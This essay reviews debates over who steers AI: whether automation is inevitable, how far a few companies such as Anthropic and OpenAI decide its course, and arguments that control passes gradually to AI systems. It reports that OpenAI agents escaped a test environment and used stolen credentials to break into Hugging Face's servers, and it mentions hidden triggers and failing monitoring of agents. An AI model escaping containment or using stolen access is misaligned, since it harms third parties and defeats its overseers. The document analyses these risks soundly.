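Dafoe's main example is Japan, which made a real choice about technology that lasted only until a stronger power overturned it. The Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was largely lost. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what their cannon could do to the shore, and promised to come back with more. After some 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

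### No choice, or only costly choices

This view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, AI will develop along the same course whatever anyone does. In the weak version, people can choose otherwise but will suffer losses, sometimes so large that few will accept them. Barnett and colleagues seem to state the strong version when they call the future already fixed, but they qualify this with "to a first approximation" and "roughly," and they accept that people can delay a technology. Dafoe's argument supports only the weak version. The shoguns' policy outlived everyone who adopted it, and if people delayed AI for 200 years, few today would say they had no choice.

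Dafoe's mechanism also works only if someone adopts the technology, gains a large advantage from it, and can press that advantage against those who refuse. Nobody would be under this pressure if everyone able to build the technology agreed not to and could check that the others complied. Dafoe says a globally coordinated humanity could deploy AI only as far as was safe. Competition may well explain why no single company or country can hold back for long, but it does not rule out their holding back together. The payoffs in an AI race may, however, make such an agreement hard to reach.

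People's choices can also affect when a technology arrives. Dafoe thinks each invention has a window of time in which it is likely to appear. The main ideas behind neural networks had to wait until computing was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, and then someone was bound to find what worked. Drago believes that people brought AI forward by decades through choices that were not obviously profitable. His examples include Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the founding of OpenAI as a nonprofit. If Dafoe is right about the window, those choices probably brought AI forward by years instead. Even a few years would be a lot of time for testing and lawmaking when AI abilities grow this fast.

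### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

Drago complains that the founders' position is unfalsifiable, because whenever people gave up a technology, defenders of the position can say the technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is fair, but one can avoid the problem by judging a technology's advantage separately from whether people gave it up. For each technology that people restrained, one can ask whether it was as profitable as AI and as useful in war.

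| Technology | What people did | As profitable as AI? | As useful in war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Did not develop it | No, a clone takes about 20 years to grow up | No |
| Civilian supersonic flight | Retired Concorde in 2003 | No, few passengers would pay the fares | No |
| Geoengineering | Has not used it at scale | Perhaps in total, but everyone shares the benefit | Little |
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries that considered them stopped | No | Yes |

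Human cloning is the hardest case for Barnett and colleagues, who call it an apparent counterexample to their view. They reply that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This seems right, but it implies that people can leave a technology alone for a generation, which is a longer delay than most people who want to slow AI are asking for.

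The end of civilian supersonic flight fits the founders' view quite well. Concorde was expensive to run, and the United States had banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise, which left few profitable routes, so airlines gave up supersonic flight. Air forces went on flying supersonic jets because they helped to win wars.

The failure to pursue geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, is harder to explain by a lack of value. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries and global organizations are forgoing a benefit of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a country that cooled the planet would also cool it for its rivals, so it would gain little advantage over them. Dafoe's mechanism depends on relative advantage, and AI offers a large one to whoever has it first.

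Nuclear weapons are probably the closest military parallel. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. This is strong evidence that individual states can give up a decisive weapon, although some that did could rely on a nuclear-armed ally. But several states still have nuclear weapons, so it isn't evidence that the world can do without them. If AI followed the same pattern, many countries could decline to build frontier models, but someone would still build them.

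Maas lists many lesser-known cases of restraint, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons, an early Soviet version of the internet, and weather control in war, which treaties ended. Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens because they hear much more about weapons that were built than about those that weren't. People also tend to assume afterward that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when it was abandoned because of fear of the risks, public pressure or a bureaucratic feud.

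The list includes AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, canceled a ten-year program to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. The cancellation delayed one route to AI but did not prevent the technology, and it happened when AI had little to offer.

Some of the conditions that made restraint easier in other cases are weak or missing for AI. According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Companies can now sell each new AI model within weeks of finishing it. No technology in this record was both as profitable as AI and as useful in war, so the record refutes the strong thesis as a general law but is weaker evidence about AI.

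### Making alternatives and learning to coordinate

Drago's best example of people steering a technology is renewable energy. The founders argue that people can restrain a technology when something else does the job nearly as well. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price. Renewable energy now competes on cost because governments and investors chose to fund solar and wind power while it was still uncompetitive. It is uncertain whether AI allows anything similar, since a substitute would have to match the economic and military advantages of full automation without the harms. But the founders cannot assume that the lack of a substitute is permanent.

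The AI researcher Jan Kulveit also questions the founders' assumption that humanity will go on acting as a crowd of rivals. Kulveit agrees that humanity is poorly coordinated today, but thinks the long trend is toward more deliberate action, and that a civilization capable of it could choose its path through the tech tree. People can work to improve their capacity to coordinate. Kulveit therefore sees a race between those building tools for cooperation and those building machines that make human labor worthless.

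AI might help rivals coordinate. Dafoe describes how two parties could each send an AI negotiator into a sealed exchange that reveals only the final deal, so neither would have to fear giving away secrets. Google DeepMind has also tested what it calls a Habermas Machine, which summarizes people's political opinions and drafts statements they can agree on, and reported that it wrote better consensus statements than human mediators did. But agreeing on a statement is much easier than getting rival powers to give up an advantage. Dafoe also warns that AI systems may find it harder than humans to trust one another, because their goals could be stranger and a hidden trigger could change their behavior completely. Kulveit has shown that the founders leave out a possibility. No one knows yet whether coordination can improve as fast as AI does.

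People's beliefs about whether AI's course is inevitable may affect that course. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that such beliefs have real consequences when influential people hold them. An official who is sure that no agreement on AI could hold has no reason to propose one, and the lack of agreements then seems to confirm the official's belief.

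### Why inevitable does not mean desirable

The founders' last claim is that full automation would be good and that people should speed it up. They expect great material abundance, medical advances that could lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. These benefits would be enormous. But showing that automation is inevitable would not show that it is good, because many things that nobody can prevent, such as aging and earthquakes, are bad. Barnett and colleagues do argue separately that it would be good, but only briefly, and they say little about what could go wrong.

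Barnett was more worried in an earlier article that Drago quotes, putting the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Mechanize answers that people could live on government support, investments or charity, since rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale. Drago objects that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer need. Many states that live off oil revenue, for example, treat their people badly.

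Even a determinist can reach the opposite conclusion about automation. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that technology largely shapes society and finds this alarming for the same reason as Drago. It also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. *Human agency at stake*, a reply from the left, also accepts that automation will come, but argues that how fast it comes, where, and who owns the machines are still undecided.

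If full automation is coming anyway, hurrying it only brings the benefits sooner. That could mean a cure in time for someone with a fatal illness, which is a serious argument for speed. But hurrying would also leave people less time to make AI systems safe and to work out how those without wages will live. Barnett and colleagues would have to show that the earlier benefits outweigh the harm from being less prepared, and their argument that automation is inevitable does not help them do that.

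## The view that a few companies direct AI and everyone else follows

Even if competition forces companies to keep building AI, their executives still decide which models to sell, to whom, and with what limits. Some critics think these decisions deserve more attention than the competitive pressure behind them.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and public decisions can keep up. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. In Karpf's view, new technologies develop toward whatever makes money, and regulation can change what makes money.

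Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, made a similar case the same month. She welcomed the idea of a slowdown but objected to letting companies that profit from AI decide alone how much risk society should accept. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue more generally in *Power and Progress* (2023) that powerful people have usually steered new technology to suit themselves, and that everyone else shared in the gains mainly when they were organized enough to insist on it. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, discusses the book along with two others.

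### The argument step by step

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A handful of executives decide which models to train, release, restrict and withdraw.
2. The people who bear the consequences have no vote on those decisions.
3. The companies' promises to restrain themselves are voluntary, and whoever made such a promise can revoke it.
4. So talk of "humanity" losing control of AI hides who has control now.

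Executives make most of the big decisions in a model's release cycle, but their number has grown because more companies now compete at the frontier.

People don't vote on new AI models, but they don't vote on new cars or phones either. They decide whether to buy them. That choice does little to protect someone harmed by a product they never chose. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) recounts that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI set up the test. OpenAI lost control of agents it had built, in a test it had designed, so it would be misleading to describe this as humanity losing control of AI. Ramos accordingly treats the incident as a question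 of who is liable and how victims can get redress.

There is also some evidence that companies can undo their own safeguards. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups. The new arrangement may work as well as the old one, but no outsider had to approve the change. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise Amodei's proposals whenever they get in the company's way. Karpf believes Amodei's worry about AI is sincere, but observes that it was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

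Critics also suspect companies of trying to write the rules that would bind them. In June Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block models it considered too risky, and The New Republic mocked the idea of an executive writing regulations for the products that were making him rich. From the right, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the plan to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no cheap generic drug could pass. The plan would have let the government block Anthropic's models too, so it was not simply a way to keep power. But a rich company can afford regulation more easily than a small one, so the suspicion is reasonable whatever Amodei's motives are.

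Because companies compete, we can know which ones make the decisions without knowing how much choice they had. In this respect the conclusion goes further than the premises. Three disputes in 2026 give some idea of how much choice companies have.

### Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The company believed AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It instead gave selected organizations early access through *Project Glasswing*, so they could secure software that billions of people depend on before attackers had similar tools.

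According to Fortune (2026), the partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that about 150 more received invitations in June.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos fits this view well. A few people at the company judged the model too dangerous to sell freely, chose which partners could have it, and later added to the list. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several government agencies before anyone outside the company had access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but informing officials is different from asking their permission. The partners could use Mythos to scan open-source code as well as their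 own, so some of the benefit reached people who were not on the list. Still, a small software maker without access could only hope that someone who had it would find the flaws in its product first.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. OpenAI publicized that model's dangers while withholding it, then released it in full within the year. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview probably gave defenders valuable time if the danger was real, but it was partly advertising if the company exaggerated the danger. Either way, Anthropic made the decision, and outsiders could hardly check its judgment of a model they could not use.

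The restriction is also evidence against the strong view that competition leaves companies no choice, since Anthropic could have sold the model widely but kept it off the general market.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had much less success deciding how the US military would use AI. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not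 anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but would not let a vendor hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

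Amodei refused. On February 27 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Hegseth, a cabinet member, was making a complaint about Amodei similar to Karpf's.

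The Pentagon had a serious argument, because a commander should not have to wait for a software company's approval during an attack. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that military operations become uncertain when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to their limits.

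Anthropic had less control than that suggests. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it, alter it or shut it down. The two limits were contractual promises that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Its influence came during training, when it shaped what the model would refuse to do.

Judges have disagreed about whether this influence makes Anthropic a supply chain risk. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing it. Lin also found that the law Hegseth had relied on concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which did not describe Anthropic. On September 25 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different, broader law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held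 that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training restrictions into it, and that the company's motives did not matter. By that reasoning, the government could exclude a supplier merely because it can push out software updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

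For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defense work. The appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

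This dispute fits poorly with the idea that everyone else follows the companies. Anthropic could refuse to take part, but it could not decide what the military would do with AI. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. If every frontier company had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had a much harder time.

The government's power also had limits, since it never got Anthropic to accept its terms. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Yet the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports.

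The critics have a stronger case about who took part in the decision. Executives and officials negotiating a contract argued over the use of AI to watch Americans. Voters had at least elected the president, but they had no direct say in the terms.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Employees might be able to restrain their executives. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang suggests how risky that can be, although the company and the researchers disagree about why it happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company. METR published its report in late August, and OpenAI fired the three researchers about a month later.

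Korbak says that OpenAI gave only one reason for firing him, and only verbally: the way he had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies leaking any intellectual property. Wang fears that remaining staff will think they could be fired next if they raise concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes all three.

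OpenAI replied with a public statement and an internal memo, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In the statement, reproduced in *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (ETV Bharat, 2026), OpenAI says that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. OpenAI denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns.

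According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution about a sensitive subject.

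Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. Both could be partly true, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and also been right about the danger. They had warned inside the company that new model designs might speed up AI progress while making the systems harder to understand or control. Such a design would be valuable to competitors, so OpenAI has good reason to protect it. But outside assessors may need to know about it to judge whether monitoring will still work, and as long as OpenAI alone decides who may see the design, it also controls who can warn about it.

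After they were fired, the researchers still published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee on October 8. The next day, OpenAI publicly repeated its commitment to let outside assessors work inside the company. It is too early to know how many of the researchers' former colleagues will keep quiet because of the firings.

### How much others can restrain the companies

Executives have to deal with investors, staff, customers, rivals and courts, all of whom have affected what companies do. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, according to a post by Wang quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Wang guessed that the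 signatories made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier companies. Customers can also influence companies. In 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Many of these pressures do little to protect people who bear the risks without buying anything. Investors mostly want growth, customers want a model that does what they ask, and a rival may supply whatever a cautious company withholds. A company under heavy pressure from all of them could still run a test that ends with a break-in at another company.

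Governments are supposed to act for everyone else, and they can overrule a company, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models. Ramos argues that companies produce while governments have a duty of care, and that a government that fails to act is guiltier than a company that negligently loses control of its agents. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. If so, companies' control over much of AI depends partly on officials choosing not to use their own power.

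### Sharing decisions without sharing the models

People who favor tight control also reply that spreading power over AI more widely could make dangerous uses harder to stop. While Anthropic keeps a model on its own servers, it can turn away a customer, cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model. If a thousand organizations had their own copies, stopping a misuse might require all of them to cooperate, and nobody could recall copies that had already leaked.

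This is a good argument against giving everyone the most dangerous models, but a weaker one against giving the public a say in who gets them. Governments license laboratories to handle dangerous germs without making the germs available to the public. In the same way, a public body could have approved or rejected the list of organizations that received Mythos without giving anyone else access to the model.

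Public control would also be dangerous. The government that might protect people from a careless AI company also asked Anthropic to drop its limit on the surveillance of Americans, though only for lawful uses. Ramos would therefore give oversight to an independent institution with the money and expertise to monitor the whole market. Governments would need to hire and train many more experts to run it, which Ramos thinks would be the best use of any slowdown.

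## The view that control is passing gradually to AI systems

Whoever directs AI today, whether customers, competing firms or a few executives, could lose that position gradually, without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces people in more and more roles, people will lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, perhaps permanently. This could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks and the owners are pleased with the results for years, whereas older accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve a system that deceives its makers and takes over.

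### Why institutions have served people

Governments, markets and cultures have often harmed people, for instance through wars and pollution, but over the long run populations have grown and people have become richer and lived longer. Kulveit and colleagues think this happened partly because people could vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions could not function without them. Factory owners needed workers who were healthy enough to work, rulers needed taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers needed readers. Even a ruler who despised the public had some reason to keep people alive, trained and fairly content.

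AI removes that reason if it can do the same things better or more cheaply. No one has to intend harm, because a company that keeps people in jobs AI does better falls behind one that doesn't, much as the Mechanize founders predict. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that AI may win such contests partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than people would. An institution that replaces its clerks and soldiers with obedient machines also loses people who could leak a document or refuse to fire on a crowd.

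### Economy, state and culture

In the economy, people have influence as workers, managers and customers. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and so does the spending that guides what companies produce. People may also stop making business decisions. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice and then watches the share price plummet, because the AI had the better strategy. The board would soon learn to follow the AI's advice, even though it would keep the legal power to reject it.

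A state depends on its citizens for money, staff and soldiers. If AI-run firms pay most of the taxes and AI runs most government offices, officials have less reason to listen to the public. Officials may also no longer understand the systems that deliver public services well enough to change them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human work), makes a similar argument and adds that such AI would make those who already have power more effective and harder to dislodge.

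It is less obvious how people could lose control of culture. Ideas that ruined the people who held them used to have trouble spreading, because a society that followed them would produce less and perhaps die out. If machines do the work, that limit disappears. AI could also create most of what people read and watch, and even become their main companion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that the change will begin earlier, with teams of people and AI assistants whose work drifts away from human values but still outcompetes the work of people alone.

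*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of disempowerment because people form the values they use to govern everything else there. It cites social media algorithms as evidence, which it says have already radicalized politics and shifted elections. Feeds clearly affect what people see, but researchers still dispute how much they have changed votes, so this evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

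People who lose influence in one of these areas would normally use their influence in another to get it back. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a party that promises to protect them. But the companies that replaced them have more money to spend on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If they persuade enough voters that replacing people is progress, the protective law fails, the companies grow richer, and the next attempt to pass one is harder. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes could also use AI to influence what they believe, making it harder for them to organize.

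The same connections could work in people's favor. Voters who still have influence can tax companies, and customers who still have money can pay for media that serve them well. Since people start with a good deal of influence in all three areas, Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why it would begin to shrink. They point to competition, which rewards whoever replaces people soonest.

### A state that stops needing its workers

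A hypothetical example shows how a government's incentives could change. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in tax, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from company profits. It spends $10 billion a year on clinics and schools. Without them, workers would be less productive and pay 15% less tax. Closing them would save $10 billion but lose $12 billion in tax, so the government would keep them open even if it cared only about its budget.

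Twenty years later, AI-run firms pay $180 billion and workers pay $20 billion. Closing the clinics and schools would still save $10 billion but would now lose only $3 billion, or 15% of the revenue from workers, leaving the minister $7 billion better off. The closures save more than they lose once revenue from workers falls below about $67 billion, because 15% of that is $10 billion.

Citizens also have less leverage over the government. A month-long general strike would once have cost the government about 7% of its yearly revenue in lost workers' taxes alone, but now it would cost less than 1%. The AI firms could put 90% of government revenue at risk by threatening to move abroad.

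But this government has also doubled its revenue, so it can more easily afford clinics and schools. It has lost a financial reason to pay for them, though officials who want to win the next election still have a political reason, and some will have a moral one.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, uses the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are well off by world standards. But Saudi citizens cannot vote out their king. A state that doesn't need its people can still treat them well, but they have little say in whether it does. Norway was a democracy long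 before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such income. But Norway still needs its people to work, so it is only a partial test.

### The argument as premises

One can set out the whole argument like this:

1. AI will come to do most of the work for which economies, states and cultures have needed people.
2. People whose work nobody needs will lose most of their economic influence.
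3. Votes and official positions will not preserve people's political influence for long.
4. AI systems that do what their users want will not prevent these losses.
5. The losses will reinforce one another faster than people can organize to reverse them.
6. So humanity could permanently lose control of its own societies without any AI takeover.

Critics have challenged every premise, and some of their objections are strong.

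### Earlier automation and wages

Machines have replaced human labor for more than two centuries, and living standards have risen enormously. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives a standard explanation. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so hands become more valuable as hammers become plentiful. Likewise, as owners accumulate machines, each new one earns less and wages rise. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this explanation, finding that capital has not been an easy substitute for labor in the US economy.

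The pattern could continue with AI. If some important goods and services still need people, demand for those people could rise sharply, and labor's share of income could even grow. But Trammell expects the pattern to end once AI and robots can do everything. Extra machines would then stay useful without extra workers, and the share of income that goes to the machines' owners would approach 100%.

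Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection in much the same way in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of their paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They say technology usually benefited people because economies needed people to take part. This seems right about the past, but it makes the first premise a forecast about how complete automation will be. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep supervising AI for decades, would reject that forecast, and if they are right, the rest of the argument may not apply.

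### Owning the capital

Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if wages disappear, people would still receive the profits because they own the companies, data centers and land. They could have AI invest the money for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax those wages heavily, and competition among easily copied AI workers might push their pay down to the cost of running a computer anyway.

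Beren (2024) replies in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* with the history of Europe's landed aristocrats. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which often belonged to newcomers. Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything, because many of the best opportunities were small, new and hard for outsiders to judge.

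Beren also argues that small losses add up. If the original owners keep 99% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they have 0.99ⁿ of the economy after *n* rounds, which falls below half after 69 rounds. If they keep 90%, it takes only seven. Even then they might grow richer in absolute terms, and Beren expects many people would live far better than today while losing control of the economy.

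But the aristocrats lost out to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to own wealth, or spend it in ways their human owners did not want. Davidson sees no competitive reason to let them own it, because someone can give an AI complete freedom to make money and still keep the profits. Beren concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to create AI agents that serve no human. Beren's better point may be that owners often have little control over the managers who run their companies, and would have even less over AI managers that were faster and better informed than the owners.

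Kulveit adds that owners depend on the state to protect their property. Davidson answers that they already do. That is true, but someone who loses their savings today can still earn a living.

Capital ownership also benefits most people much less than it benefits humanity as a whole. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans owe at least as much as they own, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The share of US corporate capital in private firms, which ordinary investors mostly cannot buy into, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI to advise them.

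### Formal power and real power

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were trustworthy. These leaders are few, and they would have excellent advice and strong reasons to stop a process that was about to sideline them.

Kulveit doubts that people who hold formal power will keep real control. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings, who could set the rates and spend the money. It still works in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say over tax rates or spending. Kulveit thinks the leaders of large institutions often serve them more than they direct them, and that AI systems built for those institutions would put the institution ahead of whoever was in charge. A US government AI that served the state in general might leave officials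 merely approving its decisions, while one that served the president personally would mean the republic had become a dictatorship.

Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. This weakens the comparison, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a process without any such fight. It also suggests that formal rights are safest when someone has the means to enforce them. Ordinary voters have been able to enforce theirs by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to serve in the army. Elections might continue if voters lost these means, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

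Davidson thinks a few people would probably end up with most of the power while everyone else lost theirs. If so, this view partly becomes the view that a few companies and leaders direct AI. Whether a few people or no one makes the remaining decisions may matter little to someone who has lost both a job and any say in government, but it affects what should be done, because a small group of people can still change course.

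### AI on the citizens' side

Davidson suggests that every citizen could also have an AI that represents their political interests, warns them of threats and helps them coordinate. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly imagines AI agents that detect manipulation and help people organize against governments and companies that abuse their power. But it warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders bypass the people who now check them.

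Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most culture influences what people ask their AI to do. An assistant could faithfully serve wishes that other AI systems had shaped. Davidson develops a related objection to his own position. People may prefer assistants that flatter them, companies may stop selling ones that tell unwelcome truths, and governments may want AI that justifies what they already plan to do. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still guesses that with reliable AI, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

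Loyal AI would help people most while they still had something to bargain with. It could help a union plan a strike, for example, but the strike would give the workers no leverage if the employer no longer needed them. It could also show people early on what they were about to lose.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a trustworthy AI might govern better. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia. Both points are objections to calling the outcome a catastrophe, but they leave open whether people could take the decisions back if the AI governed badly.

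### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) makes the broadest criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways disempowerment reinforces itself but few ways it provokes people to stop it. Yet new technology has often met resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were.

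Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy. Disempowerment might therefore advance in one country and stall in another, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become global. They could answer that countries where it stalls would fall behind in wealth and military strength, but their case would then depend on competition again.

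The historical examples support Jedlička's argument less than they might. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the writers had power because studios needed scripts. If resistance works best while people are still needed, the chance of stopping disempowerment is greatest early on, when the harm is hardest to see. Davidson expects a gradual process to give people time to understand it and respond. But Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, warns in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no clear moment when people lose control, and that handing over decisions could feel like a relief.

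### Paying people without needing them

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. In the conference version of their paper, they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Taxes illustrate the difficulty. A government that taxes AI firms to support its citizens could prevent poverty, but it would then get most of its revenue from machines, like the government in the example. The token-tax paper calls for legislators to act before governments lose their incentive to help. This would start the payments, but a later government could still cut them.

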